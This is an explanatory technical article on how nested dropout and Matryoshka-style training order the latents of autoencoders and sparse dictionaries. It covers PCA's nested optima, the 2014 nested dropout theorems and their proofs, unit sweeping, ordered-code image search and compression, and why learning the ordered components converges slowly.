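# Nested dropout, Matryoshka embeddings and nested sparse dictionaries

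## Background: autoencoders, principal components and sparse dictionaries

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called its representation. In most networks the order of the list has no meaning, so the first fifty numbers out of a thousand are an arbitrary fifty. Nested training methods, many of them named "Matryoshka" after the Russian dolls, train the early part of the list to work as a representation without the rest. The first fifty numbers then give a rough representation, the first hundred give a better one, and the full thousand give the best. Engineers use such representations to shorten the vectors that search systems store. Researchers who study the inside of language models use the same idea to organise dictionaries of many thousands of learned features.

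Nested methods follow a much older model, principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and also describes data by an ordered list of numbers. It can be proved that PCA's components are unique as long as their variances differ, and that adding another component leaves the earlier ones unchanged. It is much less clear whether anything similar holds for a large sparse dictionary, and the answer depends on exactly what PCA guarantees and why.

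Each number in a representation is called a latent, or a "unit" in older papers. The first m latents form a prefix, and truncation means keeping a prefix and discarding the rest.

### Autoencoders and PCA

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder maps an input x, made up of n numbers, to k latents z. A decoder maps the latents back to a reconstruction x̂ of the original size. Training adjusts both to make the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average over the data. If k is smaller than n, the network generally cannot copy everything and has to find a compressed description. In the linear version the encoder is a matrix B and the decoder a matrix A, so that z = Bx and x̂ = ABx. (The data here have mean zero; otherwise one subtracts the mean first.)

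PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the previous ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them.

For example, the eight points (±3, ±2, ±1) are the corners of a box. Their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 9, 4 and 1, so the principal directions are the three axes and the total variance is 14. If we keep only the first coordinate, every point has a squared reconstruction error of 2² + 1² = 5. If we keep the first two, the error is 1.

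The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 shows that nobody can do better with a linear method. Put the data points into the columns of a matrix X, and write σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … for its singular values (σᵢ² is λᵢ times the number of points). Among all matrices M whose columns lie in some m-dimensional subspace, the closest to X is the one PCA gives:

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(M)\le m}\|X-M\|_F^2=\sum_{i>m}\sigma_i^2,\qquad \text{attained at } X_m=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

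Here ‖·‖²_F is the sum of squared entries, uᵢ is the i-th principal direction, and σᵢvᵢ lists the data points' coordinates along it. The error is the variance in the directions left out.

In the formula for X_m, adding a single term to the sum and leaving the others unchanged turns the best m-dimensional approximation into the best (m+1)-dimensional one. The best smaller solution is therefore part of the best larger one. This property, called nested optima, matters more here than the error itself.

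In most problems of the form "find the best m things", the best m are not all among the best m + 1. For example, the best single location to represent two points on a line, at 0 and 10, is 5, with a squared error of 25 for each point. The best two locations are 0 and 10, with no error. Keeping 5 and adding a second location still leaves a squared error of 25 on one of the points, so no ordered list of locations is best at both length one and length two.

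### Why a linear autoencoder finds the subspace but not the components

PCA and linear autoencoders both minimise squared reconstruction error, so they reach nearly the same solution. In *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, Bourlard and Kamp (1988) connected the autoencoder to singular value decomposition, which underlies PCA. They also showed that nonlinear units in the middle layer bring no improvement if the network has no other hidden layers.

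A year later, Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described the whole error surface of the linear case. It has one minimum, up to an equivalence, where AB is the projection onto the first k principal directions. All other stationary points are saddles, most of which correspond to choosing the wrong principal directions. With two latents on the box data, there are three possible pairs. Directions 1 and 2 give an error of 1, directions 1 and 3 an error of 4, and directions 2 and 3 an error of 9, and only the first pair is a minimum. Gradient descent could in theory stall at a saddle, though Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice.

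The trouble is in the phrase "up to an equivalence". For any invertible k × k matrix C,

$$AB=(AC)(C^{-1}B)$$

so one can multiply the latents by C⁻¹, let the decoder undo it, and get exactly the same reconstructions. With 100 latents, C has 10,000 entries that the data do nothing to settle. Baldi and Hornik expected training to end at a C that looks rather random. They offered this as the reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to PCA, and why the work in those simulations seemed to spread evenly over the hidden units.

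An invertible matrix can do several different things to the latents, and they are not equally harmful. On the box data, with two latents, the best solutions include all of these:

| Change to the PCA solution | The two latents | Error with both | Error with the first alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁, x₂ | 1 | 5 |
| Sign flip | −x₁, x₂ | 1 | 5 |
| Scaling | 10x₁, x₂ | 1 | 5 |
| Permutation | x₂, x₁ | 1 | 10 |
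| Rotation by 45° | (x₁+x₂)/√2, (x₂−x₁)/√2 | 1 | 7.5 |

These rows all give the same error in ordinary training, which always uses both latents, but their errors can differ after truncation. Sign flips and scaling do not increase the truncated error. A permutation increases it a lot, but putting the latents back in order fixes this, because each one still represents one principal component. After a rotation, each latent is a blend of two components. Both rotated latents have variance 6.5, and they are correlated (at about −0.38). Reordering them does not help, because either one alone gives an error of 7.5. Even a new decoder fitted to the first rotated latent alone only reduces the error to about 6.5.

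In *σ-PCA*, Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) call rotation the worst of these indeterminacies for this reason, and the main cause of representations that differ between training runs. They call a linear transformation identifiable if the data determine it up to sign, scale and permutation. More generally, identifiability means that the data and the objective leave only one solution, apart from a stated list of trivial changes. PCA meets this standard only when the variances are distinct. If the box had been (±2, ±2, ±1), different pairs of perpendicular axes in the plane of the first two coordinates could not have been distinguished by variance alone.

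Weight penalties can remove the symmetries in stages. Kunin and colleagues showed that if training adds the same squared penalty to all encoder and decoder weights, only rotations and reflections of the latents (including permutations) remain free, because stretching a latent changes the sum of squared weights but rotating the latents does not. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) builds on this result by giving each latent a different penalty, lightest for the first. Rotating the latents then changes the total penalty too, and if the penalties are not too heavy, only the sign of each latent remains free at the minimum.

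Learning the components in order may be unnecessary for a purely linear network, because once training has found the right subspace, a singular value decomposition inside it recovers their order. Ordering during training matters for deeper networks because they have no equivalent way to recover the order afterwards.

### Two ways of forcing an order before 2014

Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, gave a learning rule that finds the components themselves, in order. Unit i has a weight vector cᵢ and an output yᵢ = cᵢ·x. After each data point the rule changes the weights by

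$$\Delta c_i=\gamma\,y_i\Big(x-\sum_{k\le i}y_k c_k\Big)$$

where γ is a small learning rate. The important part is the range of the sum. The first unit learns from the data as they are, and its weights converge to the first principal direction. The second unit learns from what remains after subtracting the first unit's contribution, the third from what the first two leave over. On the box data, once the first unit has settled on the long axis, the point (3, 2, 1) reaches the second unit as (0, 2, 1), and the direction of greatest variance is now the second axis. No later unit ever influences an earlier one.

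Sanger proved that the weight vectors converge with probability one to the leading eigenvectors, in order of eigenvalue, if the starting weights are random and the learning rate shrinks suitably. All units learn at the same time. The paper also compares the rule with the updates of a linear autoencoder and finds them very similar, except that the autoencoder has no triangular restriction on which units affect which. Sanger presents the comparison as an insight and not a proof, but it points to that restriction as the source of the order. In practice, errors in the first few directions magnify the errors in later ones, so accuracy is poor for all but the first few.

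Sanger's image-compression experiment shows how ordered outputs help compression. The network coded 8 × 8 blocks of pixels with eight outputs. Because the early outputs carried most of the variance, Sanger could give five bits to each of the first two, three to the third and two to each of the remaining five, for a total of 23 bits per block, or 0.36 bits per pixel. An earlier autoencoder by Cottrell and colleagues, with the same block size and eight hidden units, had reached 0.625 bits per pixel at best. Its hidden units had roughly equal variances, which ruled out an uneven allocation of bits. The two experiments did not hold image quality fixed, so the figures are only a rough comparison.

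Sanger's method of subtracting what earlier units explain does not carry over to networks with curved components. Matthias Scholz and Ricardo Vigário took another route in *Nonlinear PCA*, a paper they presented at ESANN (2002), a neural-network conference in Bruges. Their abstract contrasts the usual symmetric learning, which treats all components alike, with a hierarchical kind that gives particular weight to the order in which components appear. A later chapter by Scholz, Fraunholz and Selbig, in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis*, spells out the method. It uses one deep autoencoder and computes its reconstruction error several times: with the first latent only, with the first two, and so on up to all k. Training minimises the total,

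$$E_H=E_1+E_{1,2}+E_{1,2,3}+\dots+E_{1,\dots,k}$$

On the box data with two latents, this total is 6 for the PCA solution, 8.5 for the rotated one and 11 for the permuted one, although the ordinary error is 1 for all three. Scholz and colleagues point out that sorting the latents by variance after ordinary training is no substitute. The table above shows why in the linear case, because the rotated latents have equal variances and free scaling can give a minor component any variance.

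Scholz and colleagues require an ordered solution to have two properties. The first n components should explain as much variance as any n components could ("scalability"), and the i-th component should stay the same however many components the solution has ("stability"). Together, these properties mean that the best solutions of each size are nested. They interpret minimising the summed error as searching for the best k-dimensional subspace under the constraint that the (k−1)-dimensional one is also the best of its size. This interpretation is exact in the linear case because, by the Eckart–Young theorem, one set of directions minimises every term at once. This is not guaranteed for curved components. If no single solution minimises all the terms, minimising their sum gives a compromise, and the first component may be worse than the best single component.

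Later work uses both ideas. Full-prefix training, as this literature now calls it, sums the loss over every prefix length. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) introduced nested dropout, which instead draws one prefix length at random at each step.

### Sparse dictionaries

PCA on n-dimensional data gives at most n directions, all perpendicular, and generally uses all of them to describe every input. This seems a poor fit for language models, whose individual components often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, and that this works because only a few concepts matter for any given piece of text.

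A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds that assumption in. Its input x is the list of numbers at some point inside a language model, its activations, as the model processes a token (a word or piece of a word). Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which amounts to

$$f(x)=\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

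The function σ makes the latents non-negative and sets most of them to zero. Each latent fᵢ has a direction dᵢ in the decoder, called its atom, and the atoms form the dictionary. There are usually many more atoms than dimensions. In one set of experiments, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10,000 atoms on a small model's 768-dimensional activations. Few latents are active on any one token, with an average of 40 in one of the paper's main comparisons. Training keeps the number low through either a penalty on the sum of the latents or a direct limit on how many can be active.

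Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept that a person can recognise by reading the texts that activate it. They have used such latents to trace how a model computes an answer, to steer its behaviour and to compare models.

Sparsity breaks the rotation symmetry between latents but not the permutation symmetry. Suppose an input activates one latent at strength 3 and leaves another at 0. Rotating the pair by 45° gives both a magnitude of about 2.1. The reconstruction is the same, but the code is less sparse because two latents are now active instead of one. In a plain SAE, however, latent 7 and latent 7,000 can swap places without changing the error or the sparsity, so a prefix of the dictionary is an arbitrary set of atoms.

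Removing free rotation is an improvement over the linear autoencoder, but it does not ensure that the atoms are the right ones. Sparsity introduces its own distortion, called feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops responding to certain instances of it because more specific latents represent those instances instead. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names that is active on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" but not on "Lily", which has a separate latent.

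A sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary whose "female name" latent is off for some female names. Let p be the direction for "female name" and c the direction for whatever is particular to "Lily", perpendicular and both of length one. The activation for "Mary" is p, and for "Lily" it is p + c. A dictionary with atoms p and c describes "Lily" with two active latents. A dictionary with atoms p and (p + c)/√2 also reconstructs both names perfectly, but needs only one latent for each. If the penalty is the sum of the latents, the penalty for "Lily" is 2 with the first dictionary and about 1.4 with the second. The second dictionary is sparser by both measures because its "female name" latent is off for "Lily".

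A similar case occurred in a real, though small, language model trained on simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found one that was consistently active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had a separate latent. Unlike in PCA, enlarging the representation changed an existing component. This is a single latent chosen as an illustration, and the two dictionaries came from separate training runs. Still, the arithmetic gives a reason to expect more such cases, and Bussmann and colleagues describe absorption as getting worse as dictionaries grow. Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, requires each of several prefixes of one dictionary to reconstruct the input without using later atoms.

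## Nested dropout, 2014: how it orders units and why it recovers PCA

Dropout is a standard technique for training neural networks. At each step, it removes units at random, each independently of the others, which keeps the network from depending too much on any single unit. In nested dropout, Rippel and colleagues removed only units of the representation, called latents. They chose one random cut-off at each step, kept every latent up to it and removed the rest. Latent 7 is therefore never present without latents 1 to 6, but it can be present without latent 8.

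Rippel, Gelbart and Adams wanted ordered codes for fast search and adjustable compression. They also wanted to remove the freedom that lets two training runs on the same data produce different latents.

### The algorithm

For an autoencoder with k latents, a training step on one example goes like this:

1. The encoder computes all k latents.
2. A random draw gives the cut-off b. Its distribution is geometric, p(b) = ρᵇ⁻¹(1 − ρ), for a fixed rate ρ between 0 and 1. A draw beyond k keeps everything.
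3. Latents b + 1 to k become zero.
4. The decoder reconstructs the input from what remains.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that reconstruction.

With ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the draws keep only the first latent, and the average cut-off is 10. Each example in a batch has its own cut-off.

Averaged over the draws, the loss is a weighted sum over prefixes:

$$L=\sum_{b=1}^{k}p(b)\,E_b$$

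Here E_b is the average squared error when the decoder receives only the first b latents. Scholz and Vigário's 2002 hierarchical method minimises the same sum, apart from the weights. Computing the full sum for a deep network takes k reconstructions of every example at every step, whereas nested dropout takes one. Kanavati and colleagues describe the hierarchical method as similar in spirit but limited in the number of dimensions it could handle.

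The same loss can be written in terms of what each latent adds. Let E₀ be the error with no latents at all, which is the total variance, and let tᵢ be the probability that latent i survives the cut (ρⁱ⁻¹ for the geometric distribution). Then

$$L=E_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}t_i\,(E_{i-1}-E_i)$$

The loss gives weight tᵢ to the error that latent i removes, and these weights decrease as i increases. The loss is therefore lower when the latents that remove the most error come first. Rippel and colleagues give a version of this formula in terms of information, using the negative error to approximate how much information the latents contain about the input.

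If some cut-off b never occurs, the formula gives latents b and b + 1 equal weight, so their order no longer matters. (The paper names latents b − 1 and b here, which looks like an indexing slip.) If only the cut-off k occurs, all the weights are equal and the method is an ordinary autoencoder.

### Why the order costs nothing in the linear case

Nested dropout could make the full reconstruction worse, because a network that has to reconstruct well from the first latent, from the first two, and so on is under more constraints than one that only has to reconstruct well from all k.

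For linear autoencoders, there is no trade-off between the errors E_b. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a single PCA solution minimises all of them at once, so it minimises the nested loss whatever their weights.

Any other solution with the same total loss must also minimise every term, provided that every term has a positive weight. No term can fall below its own minimum, so a higher loss on one term cannot be offset by a lower loss on another. One of the terms is E_k, the ordinary autoencoder loss, so nested dropout selects among solutions that are equally good under ordinary training.

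This depends entirely on the optima being nested. When they aren't, the nested loss can reduce quality at both lengths, as in the earlier problem of representing two points, at 0 and 10, by one location and then by two. Suppose the loss is half the average squared error with the first location alone plus half the error with both. The best first location is then about 3.3, and the second is 10. The error is 27.8 with one location, where the minimum is 25, and 5.6 with two, where the minimum is 0.

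### The three theorems

Rippel and colleagues prove three theorems, assuming a linear decoder, no more latents than input dimensions (k ≤ n), and a positive probability for every cut-off from 1 to k. The cut-off distribution can otherwise take any shape. Rippel and colleagues also use a linear encoder in the proofs. They state that the results extend to an encoder with a sigmoid (an S-shaped squashing function) on its outputs, but leave out the details.

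**Theorem 1.** Every optimal solution of the nested dropout problem is also an optimal solution of the ordinary autoencoder problem.

**Theorem 2.** Let U be the matrix whose columns are the first k principal directions. Every optimal solution has decoder A = UC and encoder B = C⁻¹Uᵀ, where C is an invertible matrix for which truncation and inversion commute. This means that for each b, the top-left b × b block of C is invertible, and its inverse is the top-left b × b block of C⁻¹.

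**Theorem 3.** If the decoder's columns must also be orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one), there is a single optimum, A = U and B = Uᵀ. This is PCA, with the components in order of variance.

In an ordinary linear autoencoder C can be any invertible matrix, but Theorem 2 excludes many of these. It excludes a matrix that swaps the first two latents, because the top-left entry is zero, which has no inverse. It also excludes a rotation by 45°, because the top-left entry is 0.71 in both the rotation and its inverse, while the theorem requires the entry in the inverse to be 1/0.71, or 1.41.

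The condition in Theorem 2 still allows some matrices that are not optimal, but the proof in the paper's appendix supports a stronger statement. The proof requires that, for every b, the first b encoder rows and the first b decoder columns form an optimal solution of size b. The requirements on the encoder and decoder make C triangular in opposite directions, so C must be diagonal. Each latent can then only be stretched or flipped separately, and orthonormality only fixes the scale.

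The usual qualifications for PCA also apply to Theorem 3. Bao and colleagues state explicitly that the variances must be distinct and that the solution is unique only up to sign.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which extends nested dropout to sparse autoencoders, still includes orthonormality as a condition when it restates the theorem. Orthonormality does not produce the order, however, which matters for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions because their atoms cannot be orthonormal.

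### A shorter proof

The following argument is not in the 2014 paper, but it reaches the stronger statement in a few lines. Write wᵢ for the encoder weights of latent i, so that zᵢ = wᵢ·x, and aᵢ for its decoder column. The reconstruction from the first b latents is the sum of the first b terms aᵢwᵢᵀx. At the optimum this reconstruction is the best possible of its size, which means that it equals the projection P_b onto the first b principal directions:

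$$\sum_{i=1}^{b}a_iw_i^{\top}=P_b=\sum_{i=1}^{b}u_iu_i^{\top}\qquad\text{for every } b$$

Now subtract the equation for b − 1 from the equation for b. Everything cancels except the contribution of latent b:

$$a_bw_b^{\top}=P_b-P_{b-1}=u_bu_b^{\top}$$

So a_b must be a multiple of u_b, say s·u_b, and w_b must be u_b/s. Latent b is therefore the b-th principal component, up to scale and sign.

If the cut-off b − 1 never occurs, there is no equation to subtract. If two variances are equal, P_b is not unique when the cut-off b falls between them. The last latent also needs a gap between λₖ and λₖ₊₁, and the data must vary in every direction for the optimum to determine the encoder. The subtraction also requires a shared decoder, meaning that latent i has the same decoder column aᵢ at every prefix length. Otherwise, the earlier terms would not cancel.

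In *Operator SVD with Neural Networks via Nested Low-Rank Approximation*, Ryu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the same subtraction, which they call telescoping, for operators, the infinite-dimensional counterparts of matrices. They train neural networks to approximate an operator's singular functions, for example to find the energy states of a hydrogen atom. They do not require orthonormality, and they prove that any positive weights on the prefixes recover the ordered functions as long as the leading singular values, including the first one left out, are all distinct.

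These results describe the best solution, but gradient descent could in principle stop somewhere else. In *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove that for a linear autoencoder with equal weights on all prefixes, every local minimum is global, and the decoder columns at a minimum are the principal directions in order, up to scale. The rotated solutions, which are minima of the ordinary loss, become saddle points. If some variances are equal, the corresponding columns only span the right subspace. Bao and colleagues point out that this loss is the nested dropout loss averaged over a uniform distribution of prefix lengths.

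That average is cheap to compute when the decoder is linear. Two latents survive together exactly when the later one survives, so the loss for any distribution of cut-offs is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2-2\sum_i t_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,(a_i\cdot x)\big]+\sum_{i,j}t_{\max(i,j)}\,(a_i\cdot a_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$$

When every t equals 1, this is the ordinary loss. The nested version gives the same terms fixed weights, so it takes hardly any more computation. Oftadeh and colleagues tested their equal-weight loss on images of handwritten digits, reducing 784 pixels to 100 latents. Digits reconstructed with only the first ten decoder columns looked far better than those from an ordinary linear autoencoder also cut to ten columns.

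### An example with variances 4 and 1

For example, suppose an autoencoder has two latents and its two-dimensional data is uncorrelated, with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The cut-off keeps only the first latent with probability one half, and otherwise keeps both.

Suppose that the first latent measures the data along a direction at angle φ to the first axis, and the second latent measures them at right angles to it. The variance along the first direction is 4cos²φ + sin²φ. The total variance is 5, so the error with the first latent alone is

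$$E_1=5-4\cos^2\varphi-\sin^2\varphi=1+3\sin^2\varphi$$

With both latents, the error is zero at every angle. The nested loss is half of E₁:

| Solution | Error with first latent | Error with both (ordinary loss) | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0° (PCA) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| φ = 45° | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| φ = 90° (latents swapped) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Latents x₁ + x₂ and x₂ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All four solutions have the same ordinary loss, but the nested loss has its minimum at 0°. The last row satisfies the condition in Theorem 2, yet its nested loss is twice the optimum. Its first decoder column lies along the first axis, so the first latent alone reconstructs (x₁, x₂) as (x₁ + x₂, 0). The second column, (−1, 1), corrects this error only when both latents are present.

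Changing the weights alters the size of the penalty but not the location of the minimum. With a geometric distribution at ρ = 0.9, the cut-off equals 1 in a tenth of the draws. The loss is then 0.1 at 0° and 0.25 at 45°, a gap of 0.15, compared with 0.75 under equal weights. The smaller gap gives gradient descent a weaker signal.

The same example shows what happens when each condition fails. If the cut-off 1 never occurs, every row of the table has a loss of 0. If both variances are 4, the error with one latent is 4 at every angle. If each prefix length had its own decoder, the latents x₁ and x₁ + x₂ would be optimal, because the two-latent decoder could recover x₂ by subtraction. With a shared decoder, the first column has to point along the first axis to give the best one-latent reconstruction from x₁. Even the best second column then leaves an error of 0.8 with both latents.

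### Late latents and unit sweeping

The geometric distribution rarely produces a cut-off near the end of a long list of latents. At ρ = 0.9, the cut-off exceeds 50 in about 0.5% of draws and reaches the 100th latent in about three of every 100,000. In all other draws the 100th latent is set to zero and receives no gradient, so its average gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability that the cut-off reaches it.

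Rippel and colleagues also trained a network with a 512-latent code at ρ = 0.97 for two passes over 79 million images. At that rate, the last latent is kept about once in six million draws, or for roughly 28 examples during training.

Their remedy was unit sweeping, which relies on how seldom an early latent appears with a much later one. When latent i is present, a later latent j is present with probability ρ^(j−i). (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would give a probability above one.) At ρ = 0.9, a latent 50 places later is present in only 0.5% of cases, so the early latent can converge almost as if the later ones did not exist. Once it has converged, one freezes it, omits its gradients and moves on to the next. In Kanavati and colleagues' description, the cut-off draw can also start further along. When the first 90 latents are frozen and the draw starts at 91,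 the 100th latent survives in 39% of draws.

In the linear case, a theorem by Ryu and colleagues supports this. If the first b − 1 components are correct, minimising the prefix-b error over component b alone gives the correct component b. The theorem assumes that the earlier components are exact, so errors in them could carry over to later ones, as they did with Sanger's rule. Latents are also harder to freeze separately in a deep network, because they share the encoder's earlier layers. Ryu and colleagues note that in a shared network, imperfect later functions can disturb earlier ones that were already right. Kanavati and colleagues point out that sweeping through many latents one by one also takes longer than training them together.

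Rippel and colleagues compared training with and without sweeping on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour images), using 100 latents and ρ = 0.9. They show pictures of the learned filters, in which later filters have finer detail, but give no error values for the comparison.

A uniform weight penalty would also overwhelm the small reconstruction gradients of late latents. The remedy was to adjust each latent's penalty during training so that its gradient stayed in a fixed ratio to the reconstruction gradient.

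Even when late latents receive enough training, the model reaches the exact components slowly because of the shape of the loss.

### Searching a million codes

The main application in 2014 was image search. Each image had a binary code, and the task was to find the stored images most similar to a query image. One method compares the query's code with every stored code. Semantic hashing instead uses the query's code as a memory address and looks up all addresses that differ from it in at most a few bits. This is practical only for short codes, because a 2,048-bit code has about 2.1 million addresses that differ from it in exactly two bits.

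Ordered codes allow a simpler search. The first bit divides the collection into two groups, the second divides each of those, and so on, forming a binary tree. The search follows the query's bits down the tree and stops just before the group that shares its prefix falls below a chosen size. Rippel and colleagues obtained bits from a trained autoencoder by setting a threshold for each latent that split the images in a fixed proportion, 20 to 80 in the main experiment. An extra penalty encouraged similar images to have similar codes.

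On a million codes of 2,048 bits each, a search took about 200 microseconds on average. Rippel and colleagues described this as 15,000 times faster than a linear scan or semantic hashing in the preprint, and "about 4 orders of magnitude" faster in the published version. Two years later, in his doctoral thesis, *Sculpting representations for deep learning*, Rippel claimed only that image retrieval was hundreds of times faster, on codes hundreds of times longer than had been feasible.

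The larger ratio is probably due partly to a slow baseline. It implies that a linear scan took about three seconds, but a million 2,048-bit codes occupy only 256 megabytes, which a 2014 computer could read in a small fraction of that time.

The length of the codes also matters less than it seems. If the bits were independent, a search that stopped at groups of 32 images would use only about the first 21 of the 2,048 bits, and 36 bits should be enough to single out one image among all 79 million. In the paper's two examples, however, the search needed 158 and 465 bits to single out an image, so many of the bits evidently repeated information from earlier ones.

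The quality of the results is much harder to judge, because the paper shows sample images but gives no accuracy scores. One obvious weakness of the search is that it never goes back up the tree. Two images whose codes differ only in the first bit end up in different halves of the collection, even though the usual measure, the number of differing bits, puts them just one bit apart. Rippel and colleagues argue that the number of shared leading bits is the right measure for these codes, since training required every prefix to reconstruct the image. They also acknowledge that their unsupervised methods had not been competitive with the best supervised ones.

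The experiment used images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that MIT withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory labels. The Next Web (2020) reported that MIT asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, so nobody can now properly repeat the experiment on the same data.

### Compression by truncation

The second application was compression with codes that can be cut to any length. A sender encodes an image once, and each recipient receives as many bits as the connection allows. The paper's example is YouTube, which stored seven versions of each video at different resolutions. A single ordered code could in principle replace them.

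In this application, the cut-off distribution p(b) can be read as the share of recipients who can receive exactly b bits, which makes the nested dropout loss the average error over all recipients. In the linear case, these shares don't affect the optimum, because PCA minimizes the error at every code length. In a deep network, the best codes of different lengths may conflict, and the shares then determine which recipients get worse reconstructions.

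Rippel and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, using a network with one hidden layer and 1,024 latents. Reconstructions from the longest code look very similar to the original images, which take 24,576 bits each. They compared ordered codes with three alternatives: an ordinary autoencoder cut off at an arbitrary point, the same autoencoder with its latents ranked after training, and JPEG. The ranking came from Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method that estimates how much removing each unit would increase the error, and removes the least important units first. They report the results only as curves. The comparison with JPEG means little, as they explain, because JPEG is not designed for such small images.

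Optimal Brain Damage is the more interesting alternative because it needs no special training. But ranking latents after training can only correct their order; it can't undo a rotation. In the example with variances 4 and 1, if the latents are rotated by 45°, keeping either one alone leaves an error of 2.5, and no ranking can reduce that to 1.

Truncation has since become common in image generation. Many image generators work on tokens, a short sequence of vectors that a separate network called the tokenizer computes from the image. A variable-length tokenizer lets the user keep fewer tokens to save computation. According to *Variable-Length Tokenization via Learnable Global Merging for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), existing tokenizers of this kind mostly use nested dropout, dropping whole tokens instead of single latents.

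Later papers tend not to use the geometric distribution. *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images* (2025) draws the cut-off uniformly and reports a PCA-like order, with the largest share of the variance in the earliest tokens. A uniform draw trains late units much more often. With 100 units, the last one is kept in 1% of draws, over 300 times as often as with a geometric distribution at ρ = 0.9.

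Uniform draws also give each length little training. *FlexTok* (2025) points out that with 256 tokens, each length occurs in only about one training example in 256. One schedule it tests rounds the draw up to the next power of two, which leaves nine possible lengths. But skipping lengths violates the condition that all three theorems share, since the loss then no longer fixes the order of tokens between one permitted length and the next. *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (2026), a comparison of tokenizer designs, trains on every length for the related reason that one cannot tell what each token adds if several are always added together.

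## Ordered codes after 2014: slow training and deep models

For a linear autoencoder, the optimum of nested dropout is the ordered principal components, but gradient descent can take a very long time to reach them. Bao and colleagues explained why by analysing two losses that share this optimum. The first averages the nested dropout loss over all cut-offs instead of drawing one at random. This removes the sampling noise that keeps the original version from settling exactly on the PCA subspace. The second adds the unequal weight penalties described earlier to the ordinary loss, with the lightest penalty on the first latent.

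### Why the components take so long to learn

Under either loss, training has two stages. First, the reconstruction error falls quickly as the latents come to span the right subspace. The latents then have to rotate within that subspace until each one matches a single component. Rotation doesn't change the reconstruction from all k latents, so only the ordering part of the loss, which is weak, drives the second stage.

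For nested dropout, one can calculate how weak it is. Take a correct solution and rotate latents i and j by an angle θ in the plane they share. Let λ be the variance of a component and t the probability that a latent survives the cut. The loss then rises by

$$(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)(t_i-t_j)\sin^2\theta$$

With variances 4 and 1 and equal chances of keeping one latent or both, this is 3 × 0.5 × sin²θ, or 0.75 at 45°, as in the earlier example.

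Both gaps shrink as the code gets longer. The survival probabilities start at 1 and can't fall below 0, so neighbouring latents differ by at most 1/(k − 1) on average. The variances also lie within a limited range, so their average gap shrinks in the same way. The penalty for mixing two neighbours therefore falls roughly as 1/k². With a geometric distribution, the gaps in survival probability are much smaller near the end of the code. At ρ = 0.9, the survival probabilities of latents 99 and 100 differ by about three in a million.

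Gradient descent moves slowly along a direction with a small slope because it uses one step size for every direction. The direction with the largest curvature limits that size, since a larger step would overshoot and diverge. Here that direction changes the scale of the largest component, and a step small enough to avoid diverging barely rotates the latents. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number, and a loss with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. The number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the condition number, or to its square root with momentum.

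For nested dropout, Bao and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least

$$\frac{8\lambda_1(k-1)^2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_k}$$

even if one picks the best cut-off probabilities with full knowledge of the variances.

Unequal penalties are ill-conditioned for a different reason. The proofs require every penalty to be smaller than the smallest variance λₖ, because a heavier one could switch off its latent. All k penalties have to fit into that narrow range, so neighbouring ones are nearly equal. The corresponding bound is

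$$\frac{2(k-1)(\lambda_1-\lambda_k)\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}(\lambda_i-\lambda_k)}{\lambda_1\lambda_k}$$

For data whose variances are k, k − 1, and so on down to 1, the two bounds come to:

| Latents | Nested dropout, at least | Unequal penalties, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 580 |
| 20 | 3,040 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 79,200 | 951,000 |

Unlike nested dropout, penalties also distort the reconstruction. At the optimum, a component with variance λ and penalty μ is reconstructed at 1 − μ/λ of its true size. For example, a component with variance 4 and penalty 0.2 keeps 95% of its size, while one with variance 1 and penalty 0.5 keeps 50%.

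Bao and colleagues note that all this barely shows in the training or validation loss. Someone watching only the reconstruction error would conclude that training had finished.

To measure alignment, they found the decoder column closest to each principal direction and took the squared cosine of the angle between the two. They averaged these values and subtracted the average from 1, so the score is 0 when every principal direction has a matching column, whatever the order of the columns. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with 20 latents, equal penalties never aligned the latents. Unequal penalties aligned them slowly under gradient descent with momentum. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, sped up both ordering schemes.

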